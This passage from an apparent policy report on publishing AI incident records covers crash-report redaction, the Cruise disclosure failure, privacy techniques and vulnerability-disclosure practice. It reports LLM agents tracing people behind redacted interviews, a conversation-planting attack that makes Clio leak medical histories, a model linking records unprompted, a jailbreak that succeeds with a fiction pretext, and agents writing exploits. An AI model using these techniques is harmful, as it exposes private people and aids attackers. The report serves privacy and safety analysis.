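- A vehicle needed towing, if the reporting company's vehicle had an automated driving system.

Companies must also file monthly reports of some lesser crashes involving automated driving systems. The earlier version of the order gave companies one day to first report a serious crash, and it also included towing among the criteria for reporting driver-assistance crashes. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* says the 2025 version "significantly eases" some duties. Fines for failing to report fully or truthfully can reach about $139 million for a related series of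 violations.

NHTSA publishes most of each report. It says that police and existing crash databases already make this kind of information widely available, and it tells companies that it gives no assurance of confidentiality. This responds directly to *Argus Leader*, which made such assurances important to confidentiality claims. Companies may claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its "operational design domain" (the conditions for which the company designed the system), and the narrative of the crash.

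The order directs companies to bracket only the words in the narrative that qualify for confidential treatment, and warns that a claim does not guarantee such treatment. But the online form hides the bracketed words as soon as the company marks them, before NHTSA has judged the claim. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. If all these companies face competition, it is hard to explain Tesla's practice by the nature of crash narratives.

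When The Washington Post sued for the withheld data, Tesla argued in 2025 that rivals could use it to assess how well each version of its software performs. This is plausible for the version field, especially across thousands of crashes, but it is a weak reason to withhold where a car was and what hit it. Consumer Reports (2026), in comments to NHTSA, accepted that some technical details deserve protection but argued that information about a crash on a public road should rarely count as confidential.

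### What one redacted entry reveals

On 31 October 2025, just after 3 a.m., a pickup truck hit a Tesla Model 3 from behind on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and the Tesla's driver died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how reporters at Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, matched the crash to one of Tesla's redacted filings. For this and other crashes, the reporters convert the filing's timestamp to local time, then compare the time, city, vehicle and outcome with police and press accounts.

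| Field in the Mesa filing | Public content | What a researcher can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Place, month and vehicle | Mesa, October 2025, 2020 Model 3 | Which local crash reports to check |
| Time | Given in Coordinated Universal Time | Whether it matches the time police gave |
| Speed before the crash | 0 mph | The car had stopped in a live lane, but not why |
| Driver assistance | Verified as engaged | Someone used the system, or tried to, within 30 seconds of the crash |
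| System version | Redacted | Nothing about which software was running |
| Within design domain | Redacted | Nothing about whether Tesla meant the system to work there |
| Narrative | Redacted | Nothing about alerts, the driver's response or the reason for stopping |

The filing is good reason to ask whether the system stopped the car by mistake, but it doesn't establish that it did. The driver might have stopped the car or fallen ill, or the car might have broken down. Even the word "engaged" doesn't prove that the system was on, because NHTSA's definition includes a failed attempt to turn it on.

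The open fields are more useful when readers can compare reports. Earlier that month, another 2020 Model 3 had stopped in a live lane of a Florida freeway, and its driver also died after a truck hit it. Tesla's filing again listed a speed of 0 mph and an engaged system. Two similar deaths in a month suggest that someone should look for a shared fault. An engineer would first check whether both cars ran the same software, but Tesla has redacted that field in both filings. NHTSA can read the unredacted versions, but outsiders can't check its conclusions.

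A short, readable narrative can give the speed, setting and likely cause of a crash without revealing how the vehicle's software works. For example, The Machine Record's September 2026 entry, *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, describes a Tesla robotaxi that hit a pothole near a Dallas work zone at about 29 mph with two riders aboard, one of whom reported seeking medical care.

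The matching also weakens privacy. NHTSA's file does not name the dead driver, but the place, time and vehicle were enough to link a row to a particular death. In this case the result served the public, and the crash had already been in the news. The same method would work on a sparse record of an AI incident if someone had posted about the incident elsewhere.

### Cruise and the pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

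Cruise met with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and NHTSA the next day. Its staff played a video but did not mention the dragging, which more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about. Cruise later maintained that it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct found that staff had meant to show the dragging through the video rather than describe it, and that internet problems had probably kept officials from seeing all of the video clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its early written reports to NHTSA.

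The legal consequences came in stages:

- **October 2023.** The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.
- **June 2024.** Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission.
- **September 2024.** Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and to accept extra reporting duties.
- **November 2024.** In a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

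The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise far more, since it couldn't run driverless cars in California without them. In November 2023 Cruise also recalled the software in 950 cars to fix the fault, so that they would stay where they were after this kind of collision.

The DMV discovered the omission because it was in contact with another agency and had the power to demand evidence. According to its suspension order, the DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the complete video and received it on 13 October. The public crash database could not have revealed the omission, because it would have repeated Cruise's incomplete account. Publicity had not helped much either, because Cruise had shown some journalists a video that ended before the dragging, and they had no power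 to demand the rest.

Any duty to report AI incidents has the same weakness, because the company writes the first account. A regulator can check that account only if it can demand the underlying record and has reason to suspect the account is incomplete. The DMV had such a reason because another agency happened to know more. More than 100 employees knew the facts, so a confidential channel like NASA's might also have worked, although nobody can know whether any of them would have used it.

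### Counting cases without knowing the total

Public access is better for finding overlooked cases and checking whether an official response makes sense. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) used NHTSA's file to count 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, including four deaths that the public had not connected to the technology. By November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) had reported three further fatal cases. Both articles relied on data that lacked the most informative fields.

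These counts do not show whether Tesla's systems are becoming more dangerous. Tesla accounts for about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, but it probably also has the most miles driven with such systems, as Lambert acknowledges. NHTSA's order requires crash reports, but not the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. MAUDE likewise contains reports of failures but not the number of times surgeons used a device successfully.

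Reporting is also uneven because a company's duty to report starts when it learns of a crash, so a company with poor data collection can report fewer crashes without breaking the rules. Consumer Reports cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators called after a month. It had been collecting data from its cars, but not in a way designed to detect crashes. Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its vehicles to have a duty to identify crashes.

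NHTSA's crash-data page lists other faults in the data. Two companies may report the same crash, which can lead to double counting, and some companies have confused driver assistance with full automation. Independent analysts can find and correct such errors when the individual entries are public, but not when the agency publishes only annual totals, as under California's AI law.

A public AI incident database would have all these faults. As in aviation, the developers that report most diligently could look the least safe. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring developers to report how many conversations or agent runs each system handled and what share they monitored. Developers may regard exact usage figures as commercially sensitive, but broad ranges would be enough to distinguish a tenfold difference in incident rates from a tenfold difference in use.

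## Tests of whether redacted conversations can be traced to people

Reporters matched Tesla's redacted crash reports to news stories using little more than the time, place and type of car. Chatbot conversations usually contain far more personal detail than crash reports, and language models can now search the web for people who match those details. In 2026, researchers used models to look for the people behind a public set of redacted interviews and found likely matches for roughly 3% to 7% of them. When the interviews were built around people with a public profile, the best models identified nearly half of those people.

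Masking names reduced the models' success only modestly. Statistics about many conversations are much easier to protect. A technique called differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what those statistics reveal about any one person, but it can't make an individual transcript safe to publish.

### How ordinary details identify someone

A direct identifier, such as a name, email address or patient number, identifies one person by itself. Ordinary details can also identify someone when combined. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives an example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Many people on a street may be wearing black suits and many may be walking dogs, but if only one is doing both, "the person in a black suit who is also walking a dog" identifies them.

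The draft, which was open for consultation until 30 October according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), treats data as safely anonymous if it passes three tests:

- No record contains a combination of details that is unique to one person.
- Nobody can link a record to information about the same person held elsewhere.
- Nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual.

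Data that fails a test may still count as anonymous if the real chance of identifying someone is insignificant. That chance can differ between recipients and usually grows as technology improves and more information becomes available.

A table is easier to clean than a conversation because the publisher knows which column holds the postcodes and can delete them or replace them with regions. In a conversation, the same information can appear anywhere and in any form. "I can see the stadium from my ward" reveals a workplace without naming it. Conversations also draw out more detail than searches do. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a search for "knee pain" reveals little, but an assistant may ask how the injury happened, and the user may reply with the time, place and sport.

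### The AOL search logs

Search terms alone can be enough to identify a person. In 2006 the internet company AOL published 21 million searches from 657,426 accounts, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006). Each account appeared only as a number. The New York Times traced number 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. Schneier's *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006) quotes the newspaper's report that she had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, homes sold in a local subdivision and several people with her surname.

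Twenty years later, Ko and colleagues gave 40 of these search histories to an AI agent with web access. They excluded histories in which people searched for their own names and chose ones that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. The agent proposed 10 identities that the researchers could support with public evidence. The rate would probably have been much lower in a random sample. Still, the result shows that data can become easier to trace long after anyone can withdraw it.

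### Experiments on interviews and chats

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI interviewer asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI. Within weeks, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reported the first matches between interviews and people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) then tested the same interviews and several groups of online accounts. The largest test, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), covered all 1,250 interviews and added 822 invented ones based on real people.

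The methods were similar. A model picked out distinctive details, searched the web for people or publications that matched them, and compared the candidates with the text.

| Experiment | Texts tested | Matches | Errors and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists' interviews that mentioned published work | 6 | Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the identities |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists' interviews about past research | 9 | 2 further matches judged wrong; the rest unconfirmed |
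| Lermen and colleagues | 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, with direct identifiers removed | 226 | 25 wrong names; all these users had linked their LinkedIn profiles |
| Ko and colleagues | 30 ChatGPT conversations with names masked | 1 person | Confirmed, because the logs came from the researchers' own group |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 Anthropic interviews | 43 | No list of true identities |
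| Wen and Li | 822 invented interviews based on real people | 47–48% for the five best set-ups | True identities known, but all had described themselves online |

The match rates for the Anthropic interviews differ so much partly because Li and Lermen's team tested only interviews that seemed promising. Of all 125 scientists, Li matched 5% and Lermen's team matched 7%, compared with 3.4% of all participants in the largest test.

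Some of those matches may be wrong. Li manually checked seven matches that the model had rated "very high" confidence and rejected one. Wen and Li counted a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four runs, but a model can repeat the same mistake. They may also have missed people because they mostly used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini.

The invented interviews solve the problem of unknown identities, but they describe people who are unusually easy to find, because Wen and Li took the details from people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about their work. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors, whose research is easy to search for, but only 6% of actors. Web searches would probably identify even fewer of the patients in the clinic example, because most patients' appointments and symptoms leave no public record.

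None of these experiments tested an attacker who already knew the person. The EDPB lists partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours among those who may be able to identify someone. If Dana's manager knew that she took lithium and had left work early that day, her short request to the clinic's assistant might be enough to identify her.

The attacks are cheap. Li spent less than $0.50 and about four minutes on each interview, so trying all 1,250 would cost less than $625. Lermen's team spent $1 to $4 per profile. An attacker also doesn't need to check every answer by hand, because high-confidence answers from the six strongest set-ups in Wen and Li's test were right 89–97% of the time. Wrong matches can also do harm by attaching a stranger's name to somebody else's diagnosis or confession.

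A model may identify people when nobody asks it to. Ko's team gave models pairs of small invented tables that had one person in common, and asked for an ordinary analysis, such as what drives customer spending. Claude 4.5 linked the person's two records in about 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. An approved safety researcher who used AI to study incident files could therefore expose someone by accident.

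Anthropic told Li that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it considered the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". This defence is reasonable only if the participants understood how easily someone could trace them. Li quotes the AI interviewer telling general workers that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Anthropic says it may share data from interviews after March 2026 with selected outsiders, such as researchers or journalists, according to each participant's choices, but users whose conversations become incident evidence usually haven't made such a choice.

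### What masking leaves behind

The simplest protection is to remove identifiers. Wen and Li tested several ways of removing them on 143 of their invented interviews. They chose only interviews that at least one model had already traced, so the percentages below measure how much each change helps, not how many people are traceable in general.

| Change to the interviews | Average success of 12 model set-ups | Most successful set-up |
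|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 97% |
| Names and similar items masked | 62% | 85% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 46% | 66% |
| Identifying passages removed | 35% | 56% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 34% | 57% |

Ordinary masking software changed only 0.4% of the characters. It looks for fixed categories, such as names and places, and misses a job description, project and date that are unique in combination. A small model trained on records of earlier attacks did much better by choosing which passages to remove, while cutting less than 3% of the text.

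How much the loss of 3% harms incident evidence depends on which 3% is lost. The placeholder "[urgent medical reason]" works for Dana's request because the lesson is about bookings. If the assistant had instead given dangerous advice about lithium, readers would need the drug's name to learn from the incident. False details are worse than missing ones because readers can't tell which facts are real.

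Instructing the model to protect privacy lowered its average success rate to 22%, but a publisher can't rely on this because an attacker can remove the instruction. Two of the five best set-ups also used models that anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. Deleting web pages would not fully solve the problem either, because three downloadable models named 15–28% of the 822 people without any search, using only what they had learned in training.

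### Grouping people together

Another protection, k-anonymity, makes each person look the same as at least k − 1 others. Suppose the clinic wants to publish a table of the 212 leaked bookings. It could replace exact ages with ten-year bands and postcodes with districts, so that every combination of age band and district appears at least five times. The table would then have k-anonymity with k = 5, and a reader who knew Dana's age and address would find at least five matching rows and couldn't tell which was hers.

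Even for tables, the method can reveal private information. If all five patients in Dana's group take lithium, the reader learns her medication without knowing which row is hers. The clinic also has to decide in advance which details an attacker might know.

Almost every conversation is unique, so to make five transcripts indistinguishable, an editor would have to remove nearly all the details that set one incident apart from another. Lermen and colleagues note that k-anonymity and differential privacy were designed for structured databases, not to protect against attacks that use the meaning of a text.

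### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Imagine two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them leaves out a single person. A publishing method M satisfies differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here Pr means probability, and ε (epsilon) is a number the publisher chooses. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.5, then e^ε is about 1.65, so no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with a person's data as without it.

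To give a count ε-differential privacy, the publisher adds random noise to it. Suppose a regulator counts people who have reported dangerous medication advice from a chatbot. The true count is 40 if Dana reported and 39 if she didn't. One person can change the count by at most 1, so for ε = 0.5 the regulator can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε = 2. This distribution peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides.

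Suppose the published figure is 41. The likelihood of this result is proportional to:

- **If Dana reported:** e^(−|41 − 40|/2) ≈ 0.61
- **If she didn't:** e^(−|41 − 39|/2) ≈ 0.37

The first number is 1.65 times the second, which is the most the inequality allows. Someone who had thought there was a 50% chance that Dana had reported should now put it at 62%, even if they know about every other report in the file.

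The published count will be within 6 of the true count about 95% of the time. An error of 6 hardly matters when there are 2,000 reports, but it makes a count of one or two almost meaningless. Differential privacy therefore works well for statistics about common failures, such as how often a chatbot gives a given kind of bad advice. It is designed to hide rare events, which may include the most serious incidents.

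Noise would also weaken the attack that Pustozerova and colleagues warned about, in which a company plants four false reports to see whether a competitor's real one brings a category to the five reports needed for publication. If the regulator applies that threshold to a count with the noise described above, the category appears 50% of the time if the competitor reported and 30% if it didn't, so the company learns something but can't be sure. If a competitor could file many reports, the regulator would need more noise to protect all of that competitor's reports together.

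Each further release weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up. Ten counts that all include Dana, each with ε = 0.5, give a total ε of 5, and e^5 is about 148. A regulator that published a new breakdown every week would have to add more noise each time or accept weaker privacy.

The inequality also shows why this method can't protect a single published transcript. Suppose D contains Dana's conversation and D′ doesn't. The chance of producing her exact words from D′ is practically zero, so the right side of the inequality is close to zero. The left side, which is the chance of publishing those words from D, must then be close to zero too, so the method could almost never publish her transcript. A model could generate a fictional conversation from general patterns in the data, but that would not be a record of what happened.

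### Clio and its successors

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe an early system for learning from chatbot conversations without having people read them. Anthropic built it to study how people use its Claude models. It works in five steps:

1. A model describes each conversation, for example by its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions.
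3. The system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries. Clio also uncovered a network of automated accounts generating search-engine spam, although no single conversation had looked like a violation. For safety work like this, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts.

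Clio's minimum group size resembles k-anonymity, but the system offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations designed to make its summaries reveal private information. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and in up to 65% of cases extracted the medical history from the target's conversation, which the researchers had invented. The attack succeeded less often when the copy analysed more conversations.

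Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing the text. Privacy testers at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the results and could not, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

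Annamalai and colleagues argue that this audit did not rule out their attack, because an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, might learn enough about a study to plant conversations in it. Anthropic replies that planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled from a huge volume of traffic and then pass human review. These steps would make the attack harder, and the test on a local copy did not include the sampling. But most of that difficulty would disappear if a regulator ran such a system on a few hundred incident files, because every planted report might be included.

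Google researchers have built an alternative with a formal privacy guarantee. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to both the grouping of conversations and the choice of keywords that describe each group, so the protection doesn't depend on a model spotting every private detail. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), which uses Urania to study image generation, reports that evaluators in the earlier tests preferred Urania's summaries to those of a system without the guarantee. That is encouraging for studying broad trends, but a detail that appears in only one conversation should not appear in a Urania summary.

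### What summaries lose

Suppose an assistant gives two people the same dangerous advice about a drug. In one conversation it refuses twice, then gives in when the user says the question is for a novel. In the other it volunteers the advice in its first reply. A summary such as "users ask about medication doses" covers both, but fixing the first failure requires more consistent refusals, while fixing the second requires better medical knowledge. Researchers could ask the system to record whether the assistant refused before complying, but they would have to suspect in advance that this mattered.

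Clio would handle the clinic leak worse. It would probably file the conversation under appointment bookings and lose the hidden instruction, the approval rule and the order in which the assistant considered them. If it did put the leak in a separate group, it would discard that group for being too small. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

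Summaries can also exaggerate. Anthropic warns that its system may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy", and that if a question forces the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will report problems even where there are none. It withheld one set of results from the Oxford group because a badly worded question had probably produced misleading descriptions. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations, so a regulator that relied on these summaries would need someone authorized to check a sample against the originals.

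### Where redaction is enough

Carefully redacting a single user's conversation can remove names, contact details and account numbers, which protects the user from casual readers. Someone who knows the user may still recognize them, and a model may identify them if the conversation describes an unusual job or event. A publisher can reduce the risk by releasing only the messages that show the failure and by testing the redacted text with a current search-enabled model. If the model names the user, the text needs more editing. Even if it doesn't, a future model might. Full publication is therefore hard to justify without the user's informed consent. Restricting access to vetted people is safer if technical controls back it up, since the EDPB warns that a contract alone may not stop re-identification.

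Masking reduces the number of people who can be traced, but a large release can still expose many. If one person in a thousand were traceable, a release covering 20 million people would expose 20,000. (The 20 million ChatGPT logs at issue in a lawsuit against OpenAI involve fewer people, because one person can have many conversations.) The EDPB says that if some people in a dataset remain identifiable, the whole dataset should normally count as personal data. Instead of releasing masked transcripts, publishers can release differentially private statistics and restrict access to the transcripts.

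Redaction works best on the log of a run with no human user, such as one in which an AI agent broke out of a test. An editor can replace each server, account and access key with a consistent label, such as "server A", without disturbing the order of events. The editor still has to remove any personal data that the agent found in other people's systems. Hiding an organisation or a product is harder. Imperial's testers linked one of Anthropic's summaries to a popular open-source project through its distinctive wording, and outsiders have tried to identify the software package in one of Anthropic's own incidents. A company may have security or commercial reasons to withhold parts of such a log, but users' privacy is rarely a good reason to withhold all of it.

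## Studies of publishing dangerous technical details

An AI agent's log can describe a working attack even with every name removed. Engineers need that description to check their own systems, but attackers can follow it too. Security researchers have studied this trade-off in ordinary software. Publishing a flaw seems to make the vendor fix it sooner, but it also brings attacks sooner. Defenders gain most when a fix is ready and users install it quickly. For hazards that have no fix, the dispute over influenza experiments in 2011 and 2012 is a better guide than software.

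### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, gives it a fixed time to release a fix (a "patch"), and then publishes. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. If the maker meets that deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install the patch. Project Zero allows only seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

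The publication deadline stops a software maker from keeping a flaw secret by doing nothing. Arora, Telang and Xu modelled this in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. A maker bears only part of the harm to its customers, so it tends to patch more slowly than is best for society, and a shorter period of secrecy can make it patch faster. In their model, neither permanent secrecy nor instant publication is best.

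In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing which product a flaw affected and when the disclosure deadline would expire, within about a week of reporting the flaw to the vendor. It kept the details of the flaw secret. A regulator could do the same for AI incidents, since knowing that a report exists rarely helps an attacker much.

*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) contains a formula that helps to show when publication is beneficial. Suppose an attacker tries k computers at random. If a fraction n of computers have the flaw and a fraction θ of their users have installed the patch, the expected number of successful attacks is k × n × (1 − θ).

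In a hypothetical example, attackers who already know about a flaw try to exploit it on 1,000 computers, 40% of which run the affected software. Without a patch, 400 attempts succeed. If publication triples the number of attempts, 1,200 succeed. If publication also comes with a patch that 90% of users install, only 120 succeed. But if only half install it, 600 succeed, which is more than if nothing had been published. Publication therefore reduces successful attacks only if more than two-thirds of users install the patch. If no attacker knows about the flaw yet, not publishing avoids these attacks until one finds it.

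### What happened to software flaws after publication

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) provide the best-known evidence that publication speeds repair. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, they estimated that disclosure made a software maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But when the software-engineering blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted how long flaws in the same data, which covers 2001 to 2003, went unpatched, the plot contradicted the popular belief that publicity makes companies hurry. One possible reason is that people report the most serious flaws privately and makers fix those first. The estimate therefore depends on how well the statistical model adjusts for such differences.

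Arora, Nandkumar and Telang measured attacks using 14 "honeypots", decoy computers with no legitimate users, so that almost any traffic reaching them is suspicious. They checked nine periods of traffic, from November 2002 to December 2003, for attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws and found attacks on only 44. They estimated the effects of publication and patching in several ways, two of which the table compares.

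| Method | Publishing a secret flaw | Patching a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing changes over time with other flaws | 0.74 more attacks per computer per day | 0.48 fewer |
| Regression that adjusts for each flaw's fixed characteristics | 0.11 more | 0.17 more |

Both methods suggest that publication increases attacks, but their results conflict on whether a patch increases or reduces them. A third model, which also accounted for the passage of time, estimated that patching reduced attacks by about 31 a day. This is hard to believe because the average flaw attracted less than one attack a day at every stage. Publication plausibly increases attacks, but the estimates of how much are unreliable.

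Attackers also seem to learn from patches, because they can compare the old code with the new and see what the maker changed. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch was available, and 40 days when it wasn't. Secrecy offered limited protection, since the honeypots recorded attacks on 28% of the flaws that were still secret. The study counted attempts rather than successful break-ins, and honeypots can't show how attackers choose a particular company as a target.

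Later work used records from real organisations. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* analysed security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. Immediate disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to slightly more targets, but slightly reduced their total number. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, also found that attacks came earlier and spread more widely, but found no change in the total. The effect was stronger when many flaws became public at once, perhaps because attackers exploit busy defenders. An AI regulator that released a year's incident files on one day could create the same problem.

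### Less time to install a patch

All of these studies describe attackers who had to write their own tools. Attacks were already following patches more quickly before AI could help much. Mandiant, Google's security firm, reported in 2024 that the average time between a patch and the first known attack had fallen from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023.

AI makes published descriptions more useful to attackers. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4 fifteen known software flaws. It exploited 87% of them when it had the public description and 7% when it didn't. The sample is tiny and the model is now old, but few experiments measure so directly how much a description helps an attacker. A year later, in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah and colleagues built a system of AI agents that produced working attacks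 for 428 of 841 published flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 each.

These results seem to favour withholding descriptions of flaws for longer. However, current models can also find flaws without a description, so secrecy protects users for less time than it used to. An attacker may discover a flaw during the weeks the developer spends fixing it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a web server. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer had seen the first signs of one of them in 2024. The security team knew of no practical attack, couldn't agree on a fix, and let the work stall for months. The Foundation calls this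 "a structural failure". Disclosure deadlines are meant to prevent such delays, although a deadline would not have given the small team more people.

On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a practical attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and on 24 August the security firm Wiz submitted another route of attack. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) credits AI with helping Calif turn bugs that had seemed harmless into working attacks. If several teams with similar tools can find the same flaw within two weeks, attackers probably can too.

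PHP planned to publish the patches on 22 October, 72 days after Calif's report. The secret got out two days early:

- **17 October.** InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack.
- **20 October.** Screenshots and the flaws' reference numbers spread online, and the security company watchTowr confirmed that the flaws were real.
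- **21 October.** PHP released the patches a day ahead of schedule. Mass attack activity began soon afterwards, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.

The public leak can't have caused the attempt on 17 October. Either somebody had passed on the details earlier or an attacker had found the flaw independently. In both cases, keeping to the schedule would have left users exposed to someone who already had a way to exploit the flaw.

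The public learned from the leak how serious the danger was but not how to respond. Daubois (2026) explains in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that the rumours recommended the wrong temporary protection and never mentioned the one that worked. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that Wednesday. Publishing an accurate emergency notice, written in advance in case of a leak, might have kept some of those sites online.

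Whittaker judged by 30 October that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass hacks. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. This is hard to tell, because few websites would be hacked whether the panic was unnecessary or the rush to patch succeeded. The case shows that ten weeks of private work can produce a patch for a very difficult flaw. It also suggests that the last days, when many organisations know about the flaw and everyone is waiting, are fragile. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, compares the flaw to an earlier one in the internet's address system and expects many more such disclosures as AI-assisted researchers audit the same basic software.

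Two days after the patches shipped, another serious flaw became public, and PHP's developers were still preparing a fix on 19 November, according to Arghire's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026).

### The H5N1 influenza experiments

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, created forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, and more than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

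That December a US advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, asked the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The editors of *Science* said their response would depend on a government plan to give the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. Health officials wanted the details so they could watch for the same changes in wild viruses.

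No such plan emerged in time. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that redacting the two papers was unworkable because national and international laws made it too hard to set up restricted access quickly. The results had also begun to spread, since Fouchier had presented some of them at a conference the previous September.

In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and reversed its position. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The members had learned more about the experiments, including that ferrets which caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died from it. The board decided that the papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the data could improve surveillance. It also valued international cooperation, which depends on countries sharing virus samples and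 results. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to favour publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

No known outbreak has come from the papers. That is weak evidence that they were safe to publish, because few people had the skill to use them and a single misuse could have been catastrophic. No one has measured how many infections the published details helped prevent.

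A 90-day deadline makes sense for software because the maker can usually produce a patch in that time and send it to every user. A vaccine, by contrast, may take years to develop and distribute, and the instructions will work just as well after 90 days. Delaying publication is useful in this case only if people use the time to build defences or to arrange access for the scientists who need the details. The board's original compromise failed largely because no such access arrangement existed when it was needed.

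### Four kinds of dangerous detail in AI records

An incident file can contain hazards that call for different treatment, even within one transcript.

| Detail | Possible repair | When to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in one product that an agent exploited | The maker can patch it | After the patch, or when a deadline expires |
| A prompt that defeats many models | Each developer can block it, but variations may still work | A general warning at once; the wording only after affected developers have tested their defences |
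| Instructions for making a dangerous pathogen | None | Never in full; publish how the model's safeguards failed |
| Test questions and answers | The test's maker can write new ones | After the test is no longer in use |

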